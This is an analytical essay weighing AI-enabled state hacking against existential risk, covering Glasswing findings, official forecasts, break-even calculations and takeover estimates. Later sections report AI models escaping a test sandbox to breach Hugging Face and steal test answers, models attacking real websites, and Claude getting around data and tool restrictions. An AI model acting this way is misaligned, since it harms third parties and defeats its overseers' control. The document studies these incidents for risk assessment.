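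In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking and treated it as a capability to investigate further. In practice, Anthropic has controlled the risk by deciding who may use which model. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. The following month, it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models.

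By October, Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access with progressively weaker safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks for users approved for defensive work and none for users approved to test networks by attacking them. For this last group, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. In the formula, such controls mainly reduce the number of groups that can use the model's full abilities. They work only if attackers don't steal or borrow an approved user's account.

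Google has defined its threshold more like Rodriguez and colleagues do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the threshold was a model that could make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. A later version that year replaced this with additional expected harm on a severe scale, which nobody can assess without an estimate like SaferAI's. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but that was a small model from early 2025, so the judgement does not apply to Google's current models.

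The three companies' standards differ too much for a simple ranking. A model that cut the cost of ordinary intrusions to a tenth could meet Google's 2025 definition, but if it found no new flaws, it would not qualify as Critical at OpenAI. OpenAI's rating is therefore not evidence that its models are more dangerous than its competitors'. None of these definitions is based directly on the number of attackers or victims.

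### Official forecasts and what happened next

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. The forecast draws on secret intelligence as well as public sources. When British analysts write "almost certainly", they mean a chance of at least 95 per cent. "Highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, and a "realistic possibility" means 40 to just under 50 per cent.

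Security on Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’* reports that the NCSC judged AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* adds that the NCSC thought this was highly likely to increase the volume and impact of intrusions. Events since then fit both forecasts. Attackers have used AI agents against hundreds of organisations, and companies that help victims reported far more breaches in late 2026 than a year earlier. But the forecasts were hard to get wrong, because the NCSC did not predict the size of the increase or how much of it AI would cause.

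The NCSC's prediction about unfixed flaws was more specific. It expected attackers to need even less time to exploit a vulnerability after its disclosure, according to Intertek, a testing and certification company. In November 2026, Google found a framework that automatically turns software fixes into exploits, which is good evidence for this prediction. The many PHP exploits that appeared that October are weaker evidence, since most of them did not work.

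The NCSC also expected that by 2027, advanced attackers with the skill to adapt AI models would find and exploit more zero-days. Google counted far more exploited zero-days in August 2026 than in an average month of 2025, though it is unclear how many AI helped to find. The forecast may have been too narrow about which attackers would benefit. The first case Google identified of a zero-day exploit developed with AI involved criminals, and a lone hacktivist using Claude found an undocumented flaw in WordPress.

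Startups Magazine reports a gloomier prediction that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 unless their defences improved a lot. Hackers were breaking into American agencies long before AI, so the breaches reported in 2026 don't by themselves confirm it. To check the prediction, somebody would need to measure how vulnerable the same systems were in 2025 and again in 2027.

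Such forecasts are hard to check even after the period they cover has ended. In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and that the threat of ransomware would grow. By January 2026, AI companies had caught many hackers using their models, and GTG-1002 had run its campaign. These cases suggest the forecast was right, but it remains unconfirmed because nobody has published a count of the extra attacks that AI caused.

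The International AI Safety Report, a February 2026 review of research by experts from many countries, described the present more than the future. It named cybersecurity among the areas with the strongest evidence of real harm (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). AI could already help with many parts of an attack, but autonomous attacks "remain limited" (quoted in TechInformed) because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps without people. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

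This was a reasonable description of GTG-1002, but it was out of date within months. Mythos Preview completed a whole simulated attack in April, and by November Google had found a framework exploiting real systems without human input. These cases show that an annual report is a poor guide to what attackers can do at the end of that year, but they don't show that agents can reliably beat a well-defended network whose staff are watching.

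### Project Glasswing and the backlog of fixes

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, so an estimate that includes only the attackers' use of AI will be too high. Even before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic started the largest test of this idea so far, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it invited about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

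After a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Of the flaws checked, 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them.

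Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds. If the two counts cover the same flaws, maintainers had fixed 2 per cent of the less serious ones, so they were putting the serious ones first.

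The low numbers were partly due to timing, since software makers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and that period had barely begun. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that came without a public notice. But it acknowledged that getting flaws fixed was a real problem. Volunteers maintain much open-source software. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

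The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public list contained 37,966 flaws and 217 fixes by 2 November. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 flaws to the list and recorded 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who did the count, called this a "staggering failure".

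The figure of 217 evidently leaves out much of what partners repaired in their own products. It comes from Anthropic's list, which grew out of the company's own scans of open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the figure as the result of the whole project, but Mozilla alone had already fixed 271 flaws. Partners can fix their own products faster because they own the code and pay people to maintain it. In three weeks, companies using another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own software.

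The total number of flaws found is just as uncertain. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of its partners. It guessed that the true impact was at least five times as great, but outsiders cannot check these figures.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic replies that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the flaws secret, but not to withhold comparisons with other models.

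Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project. The count also leaves out any undetected attacks and the roughly 30,000 flaws on Anthropic's list that are still secret.

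### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

A flaw is dangerous from when an attacker can exploit it until the last user installs the fix. Releasing a fix can raise the risk for a while, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 20 days to turn it into an exploit, so the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets the attackers do this in one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. If the company also cuts its delay to five days, it is exposed for four.

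Attackers have clearly sped up in their race with defenders. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, but other models will probably catch up.

Defenders have some lasting advantages, since they can get the best models first, have the source code, and can check a program before releasing it. If a program contained a fixed number of flaws, they might eventually find nearly all of them. Experience with Firefox suggests that this point is still some way off. Months after Mozilla's 271 fixes, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that found another 81 serious flaws in the browser. Mozilla began fixing them soon after receiving the reports. Programmers also keep adding code, and The Hacker News warns that fixes written by AI can introduce new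 flaws.

More money for AI will not solve the shortage of people who check and install fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for using Claude, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for finding flaws and drafting fixes, but volunteers with no spare time may need salaries more.

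Better defence will also reach some organisations long before others, a divide that the NCSC warned about. In the invented example, the groups made 600 attempts at a 4 per cent success rate and achieved 24 breaches. If better defence halves that rate at half of the targets and the attackers still spread their attempts evenly, the number of breaches falls to 18. But if they move all their attempts to the other half, it returns to 24. Thieves can switch targets in this way. A spy who needs one ministry's files usually can't, so good defences at that ministry may do more to prevent espionage than good defences at one company do to prevent crime.

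BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that organisations' exposure will probably increase in the near term, even as AI improves their defences. The slow pace of fixes supports this conclusion for open-source software and for organisations that are slow to update. The evidence is less clear for large companies that repair their own code quickly. In the longer run, much depends on whether vulnerabilities become as easy to fix as to find.

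### Why espionage is so hard to price

Even with a perfect count of breaches, we would still have to estimate the last part of the formula, the damage from each one. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that this is difficult for any cyberattack. A company may overstate its losses, because some customers buy later or from a competitor, and it may overlook the harm to its suppliers.

The harm from espionage is even harder to estimate, because the victim keeps the original file and may never learn it was copied. Suppose the energy ministry would pay up to $40 for a unit of gas, and the two sides would normally have agreed on $34. The other government learns the $40 limit from the stolen memo, holds out and gets $39. On 100 million units, the theft has cost the ministry's country $500 million. But nobody can prove that loss, because nobody sees the price the two sides would have agreed on without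 the theft. The ministry's negotiators might have paid $39 anyway, in which case the theft cost nothing.

The seller also gains exactly what the buyer loses. SaferAI's formula is meant to estimate harm to the whole world, and on that measure the gas theft might cost nothing beyond the clean-up. The buyer's government would be unlikely to accept that estimate. Test scores can't determine whose losses count, so an analyst has to decide that before starting the calculation.

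Many stolen secrets have no market price. GTG-20006 stole technology for a drone's vision system, and if Russia uses it to defeat Ukrainian drones, the harm will include deaths. Stolen identity records might help a security service find a dissident years later. The damage depends on how the thief uses the information, which the victim cannot observe and the thief may not have decided yet.

When spies steal a secret, investigators' fees and replacement computers are easier to count than the secret's value, but they measure only the cost of responding to the theft. A ransomware victim knows the ransom and can estimate how much money it lost while its business was closed. Dollar estimates will therefore tend to rank ransomware above espionage, even if espionage does more harm.

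## The case for putting these attacks before existential risk, and the replies

Governments have to divide money and attention between hacking that is happening now and an existential catastrophe that may never come, although nobody can reliably estimate how much harm either would do. Some writers want to put present harms first, because people can observe them, test remedies and hold somebody responsible. Others reply that a disaster from which humanity cannot recover deserves priority even if it is unlikely.

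### Who ranks what

Few well-known writers rank state-linked hacking by itself above existential risk. Most compare existential risk with present harms in general, and hacking is at most one of the harms they list.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to making this case. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. They worry more about people who use AI for their own ends than about superintelligence, and they mention cyberwarfare alongside terrorism and attempts to undermine democracy. But they think the most common problem of this kind is business practices that increase inequality. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which may exclude some of what states do in secret.

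Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell speak of present harms in general. Their 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" covered the dangers of large language models, and two years later an open letter cited it in support of a pause in AI development. They objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They called the harms of AI "real and present" and asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as complaining of "fearmongering and AI hype". Bender added that the harms had never been about "too powerful A.I.", according to Fortune (2023). None of these remarks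 mentions espionage, so they only weakly support putting espionage first.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier has changed his view of the risk from AI-enabled hacking. Soon after Anthropic's threat report of August 2025, he said "I'm not worried", according to Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. A year later, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) called AI cyberattacks "the new normal". But he did not conclude that hacking by people is the worst danger. In a November 2026 essay listed in his *Essays in the Category "Computer and Information Security"*, he described AI systems that hack on their own as "potentially the most destabilizing" kind of AI hacking. And when he and Nathan Sanders wrote in June about AI's "most urgent risk", in an essay listed in Schneier's *Latest Essays*, they were discussing the power of the billionaires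 who control AI.

Readers who want the full case for putting state-linked hacking first have to assemble it from several writers, some of whom might reject the conclusion.

### The harm is already happening

State-linked hackers who use AI have already stolen from organisations, including the drone companies and the prosecutor's office that GTG-20006 stole from. No AI system has taken over a country, so a government needs a good reason to neglect existing victims in order to prevent a harm that may never happen.

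But the observed harm from cyberattacks has been fairly modest. John Halstead, a researcher at the Centre for Governance of AI, told Transformer that NotPetya was potentially the most expensive cyberattack in history and did $10 billion of damage. Other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. He said this in 2025, before ARTEX, and such figures leave out most of the harm from espionage. Even so, losses on this scale are far from the collapse of a country, let alone humanity.

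Someone might reply that the worst attacks are still to come, such as one that cuts off a region's power in winter. That may well be true, but the argument then compares two forecasts and no longer rests on what has been observed. It is also reasonable to prepare for some disasters that have never happened. Most people think governments should try to prevent a full-scale nuclear war, for example, though none has occurred.

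### Defenders can learn from feedback

Security specialists can try a defence, see whether attacks succeed less often and change it if they don't. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes how this worked on the early internet, when worms (self-spreading programs) did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report vulnerabilities, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster. Programs that search for vulnerabilities have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they are now used mainly for defence.

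Discussing AI and vital infrastructure with Transformer, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz said, "We can't just wait for it to go wrong and then correct it." This argument applies most strongly to extinction, because nobody would be left to make the correction.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies will learn from small failures long before a large one. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so a machine that took commands so literally would never be put in charge of anything important.

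This answer works only if a dangerous system shows signs of danger in small tasks. A system that behaved well because it recognised a test would pass and then gain more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it lying. The disagreement depends on whether detection improves faster than deception, and nobody has shown that it will.

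Feedback is also poorer for espionage than for most cybercrime. A company hit by ransomware knows the same day, but UNC6508 spent more than a year in medical research networks before anyone noticed. A ministry that buys new defences and then sees no intrusions may be safe, or it may be missing them. Feedback is therefore a real advantage in defending against hacking in general, but a much smaller one against espionage, which is the kind of hacking states do best.

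### Victims and culprits have names

When hackers steal a prosecutor's mail, there is a victim to help and, in principle, a culprit to punish. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", so regulators know whose conduct to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that government limits on what AI companies may release are unfair because they burden toolmakers and their honest customers for attacks that someone else commits.

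State-linked hacking is an awkward example, though. Most of the organisations that GTG-1002 broke into remain anonymous, outsiders cannot check the evidence that China sponsored the group, and foreign courts can rarely reach spies whose governments protect them.

It may be easier to say who is answerable for an AI system that escapes control than for a state-linked attack, because only a few companies train the most capable models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test. The victim and the company responsible went public within a week of each other, which almost never happens with state espionage. However, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knew about the incident only because both companies chose to disclose it. No policy on the risks of advanced models would have required either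 company to tell even a government.

An extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, and we can know that these future victims would be harmed without knowing who they are.

### Nobody can calculate the odds of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters estimating the chance of extinction from AI have no similar past events to count and no precise model of how it would happen. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a flush from the rules and the deck. Forecasters of extinction offer personal judgements instead, and these often differ by factors of ten or more.

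Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build certain models limits freedom, while paying for better defences does not. Some opponents of licensing laws also distrust the motives behind the warnings, as LeCun did in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply even if everyone involved were sincere.

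Weak foundations are as good a reason to distrust an estimate of zero as a precise figure such as 10 per cent. A government has to decide what to do even if it never writes down a number, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the chance were small. The principle about freedom also applies to companies, because one that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never accepted.

The same difficulty affects estimates for the worst cyberattacks. Even for ransomware, which has thousands of past cases, the human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed widely about how much harm AI would add. An AI-assisted attack that disables a country's water supply has no past cases, so anyone who rejects ungrounded forecasts has to reject forecasts of such an attack too.

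### Resilience built now also helps later

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. They call several such measures "no regret" policies because they would help however AI turns out, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for software makers to defend their products with AI. A filter that catches a deceptive email works whether a spy wrote it, a model wrote it for a spy or a model sent it without being told to. The intrusion at Hugging Face "looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group", as Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote, so defences against criminals would have helped against it.

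The main alternative is to prevent most people from getting dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this can last, because the techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They expect rivals to catch up with the best models within months. A single discovery that made training cheaper could then make the policy fail.

Schneier goes further and calls all attempts at control futile. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its network, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models refused to help, because both companies limit most customers' use of them for security work. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. Schneier therefore wants defenders to have the best AI available. Security agencies from five English-speaking countries had already advised organisations to use AI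 for defence, and Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, recommended the same approach for every risk that AI increases.

A few months' delay can still be useful, because defenders can use it to look for flaws first, as Project Glasswing's partners did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that limits on access may help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. The resilience they recommend will help later only if somebody pays for it now, and they admit that the US government has done little to build it.

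Some of the measures also conflict with efforts to control a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and competition, which spread defensive tools widely, but they acknowledge that both could make such a system harder to contain. And ordinary defences might fail against an opponent far more capable than the defenders.

Where resilience helps with both dangers, it is worth funding regardless of which ranks first. This shared benefit is a strong argument for better defences, but it doesn't support ranking these attacks above existential risk.

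### Size, permanence and the warnings of November 2026

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, 10 million billion people could still be born. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, far more than any recorded cyberattack has taken.

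Many people doubt that failing to create someone is a harm, but the case for prioritizing existential risk does not depend entirely on future people. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million of them on average.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, stressed in *The Precipice* (2020) that such a loss would be permanent. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human values at about one in ten over the next century, compared with about one in 1,000 for nuclear war. These were rough personal estimates, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection fully applies to them.

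In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a much more urgent warning in a series of lectures in Toronto. He had once led work at OpenAI on making AI do what its users intend, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world as humans do now, and that a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

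His numbers answer different questions, and headlines can easily mix them up.

| Christiano's estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| About 10% | An AI takeover within the next year |
| About 1 in 3 | AI that *could* overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development |
| Near 50% | An AI takeover within three years, if AI companies take no proactive steps |

The one-year figure comes from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*; the one-in-three figure comes from Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*; and the three-year figure comes from EconoTimes (2026), *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*. If the first two figures rest on the same assumptions, Christiano puts the chance that AI able to overthrow a government would do so within the year at about 30 per cent.

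A takeover would not necessarily cause extinction, but a permanent takeover would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. If Christiano is even roughly right, the old contrast between urgent hacking and distant extinction no longer holds, because both are dangers in the next few years.

Christiano knows the subject unusually well, but his forecast is still a personal judgement, and others at AI companies have sounded much calmer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The two judgements are compatible because Bowman and colleagues were assessing models in use in the summer of 2025, while Christiano was forecasting what much more capable systems might do.

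### A break-even sum and what it hides

Suppose a government can spend a fixed budget in one of two ways. Better defences against hacking would avert 1,000 units of loss for certain. Research on controlling AI would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 10 million units. The research is worth

value = p × r × L

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, r is the fraction by which the research reduces that chance, and L is the loss. If p is 1 per cent and r is also 1 per cent, the value is 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000,000, or 1,000 units. The two choices are exactly equal, although the research only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

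| Chance of catastrophe | Value of cutting it by 1% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 units | Defences against hacking |
| 0.1% | 100 units | Defences against hacking |
| 1% | 1,000 units | Equal |
| 10% | 10,000 units | Research on control |

The results in the table also depend on r, which is just as uncertain as p and gets far less attention. Nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the chance of losing control of AI, and some research might raise it by helping companies build more capable systems. If the work has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 1 per cent, its expected value falls from 1,000 units to 200.

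If L is large enough, no realistic evidence about p can change the result, and the calculation is also no longer a way of weighing evidence. If L is 10 billion units instead of 10 million, the break-even chance falls from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. With a figure as large as Bostrom's, almost any chance above zero is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that cost-benefit analysis with infinite values tends to produce absurd conclusions, and very large finite values can have much the same effect.

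The defences may also fail, though the calculation treats their success as certain. Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them, and thieves can move on to weaker targets. If the defences have only an even chance of working, they are worth 500 units. The calculation also compares the effects of extra spending on each problem, not the overall importance of the two fields. The first ten people to work on a neglected problem may achieve more than the next ten on a crowded one, so the answer can change as funding shifts.

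Finally, the calculation assumes that the government must choose now, when it might be able to wait. An official might think there is a 90 per cent chance that there is no danger of catastrophe, and a 10 per cent chance that the danger is 10 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, so the two budgets are still equal. But suppose a study could show which is true before the money is spent. If the danger were real, the official would choose research on control, worth 10,000 units. If not, the official would choose better defences, worth 1,000. The average would be 1,900 units, so the study would be worth up to 900. This is a reason to fund research into whether loss of control is a real danger, even for someone who suspects it is imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more funding for research on AI's risks.

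### How speculative is loss of control?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true chance might be zero and further research could settle the matter. This is a more careful definition than the common one, which covers any danger that has never happened or that the speaker doesn't believe in. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in their sense. In early 2025, astronomers thought it had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, since more observation is unlikely to tell us whether one will happen in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as speculative, like the asteroid.

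In this sense, speculative does not mean negligible. Astronomers did not ignore YR4. They kept measuring.

Before the Hugging Face attack in 2026, OpenAI was testing its two models on the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards against hacking and placed the models in an isolated environment. The models broke out, entered Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to the test. They took thousands of actions over several days. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution", according to Fortune (2026), and called the incident unprecedented.

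Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models wanted power or had plans beyond the test, but loss of control requires neither. The classic worry is that a capable system will pursue a narrow goal by means its makers never intended, which is what happened here. Schneier compares the models to a genie that grants a wish in a harmful way.

The incident also weakens the argument about the robot and the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing to expose such behaviour before a system can do serious damage. The test exposed it and OpenAI could respond, which supports their view. But another company was the victim of the test, so testing is not always a safe way to discover problems.

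Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence. In September, after searching 481 million records of model activity, it reported that four of its models had reached the open internet during security tests. One attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. They attacked real targets without breaking out of anything. This accident was worrying, but it is weak evidence about whether a model would defy its makers.

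Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the cases much less serious than those it had reported earlier. But the model still treated limits as obstacles to get around, which is closer to the theoretical worry than a faulty network setting is.

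Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that companies will be unable to contain highly capable models. They also think an incident like the one at Hugging Face had an 80 per cent chance of happening by now if that is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The incident should then raise their estimate from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, which is a large change but still leaves them thinking that companies will probably cope.

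Fortune (2026) reports that officials and the public had often dismissed earlier predictions of such incidents as "hypothetical or alarmist", but that description no longer fits the claim that a model can escape a test and attack a third party. It is still uncertain whether such failures could grow into a permanent catastrophe, and that part of the risk remains speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition.

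### Writers who reject the ranking

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether hacking and existential risk are separate problems that can be ranked. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover. Narayanan and Kapoor quote "severe vulnerabilities" and the erosion of political and economic structures as examples of these harms, and note that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers such as hackers. On this view, an attack on a hospital or an election database might be a small part of an existential risk.

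The idea that accumulating harms could lead to collapse is partly plausible. A country that has lost trust in its banks, its records and its news would cope badly with a war or a pandemic. But harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair them, and Ukraine's government and army kept working through years of Russian cyberattacks. The idea is also hard to test, because almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor think accumulating harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

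In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher urge people to separate the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of who gets attention for it. Two researchers may disagree about the chance of extinction without either being dishonest or foolish. Sætra and Danaher warn that if the camps spend their time attacking each other, society may manage neither short-term nor long-term risks. A group of policy researchers took a similar position in 2023. VentureBeat quotes them as saying that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

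In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest that the camps might work together through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Someone who fears Chinese spies and someone who fears superintelligence could both vote for a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents, without agreeing on which danger is worse.

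Governments still have to choose which danger to prioritize. A minister who takes both seriously may have only one specialist to assign. Officials who agree on a law may also disagree about how strict it should be, because the answer depends on what they fear. But refusing to rank whole categories makes sense when the question is which particular measure to fund next.

### Stolen models

State theft of advanced AI models worries people on both sides. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards or monitoring. People concerned about espionage worry that state hackers who stole GPT-6 Astra's weights could use a model that capable without waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

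Theft matters to people concerned about loss of control because it could leave a company unable to stop a dangerous AI by halting its own work. Patel reports Christiano's view that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while AI was rapidly improving itself. If an American company saw its own models going wrong, it could switch them off, but the stolen copy would keep running. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, adds that a rival could use stolen research to carry on after the original company had stopped.

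AI companies' current security may not be enough to stop the most capable states. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report that the leading companies were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND. RAND designed level 3 to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and stopping the most capable states takes level 4 or 5. The report, which concerned the companies' exposure to theft rather than a known theft, relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it.

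Better security would do more to stop spies than to stop a model trying to copy itself. Most defences against spies are designed to keep outsiders out, while a model starts inside the company's network and may have legitimate access to many of its systems. The Hugging Face attack began inside such a network. Limits on how much data can leave a building would help against both threats, but background checks on staff would do nothing to stop a model.

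The two sides may also disagree about how much to spend on protecting models from theft. Narayanan and Kapoor believe rivals can match the best models within months anyway. If so, a theft gains the thief only those months, and relying on secrecy would be unwise. Christiano thinks AI could become able to overthrow a government within a year, so in his view a few months could be decisive. Schneier's wish to give defenders the best models is easier to reconcile with tight security, because a company can let thousands of customers use a model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers.

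## Surveys and experiments on how people rank the two risks

Part of the dispute is about what people believe, which researchers can measure. Critics say that warnings about extinction draw concern away from present harms, but experiments have weakened one version of this claim. Writers on both sides also cite surveys of AI researchers, which seem to contradict each other largely because they ask different questions.

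### What critics mean by distraction

In May 2023, the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* argued that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" did a disservice to people AI was already affecting. The best-known version of this argument is a Nature editorial from the same year, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that fear of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and shut others out.

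Both reasons can hold even if the public still cares about present harms. The editorial is mainly about who gets money and influence, so a poll of ordinary people can't refute it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and may also have caused the fear of extinction. Even if fear did attract investment, work on present harms could continue. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be a real distraction.

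### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether extinction stories make people worry less about AI's present harms. Its three online experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and the hypotheses were registered in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

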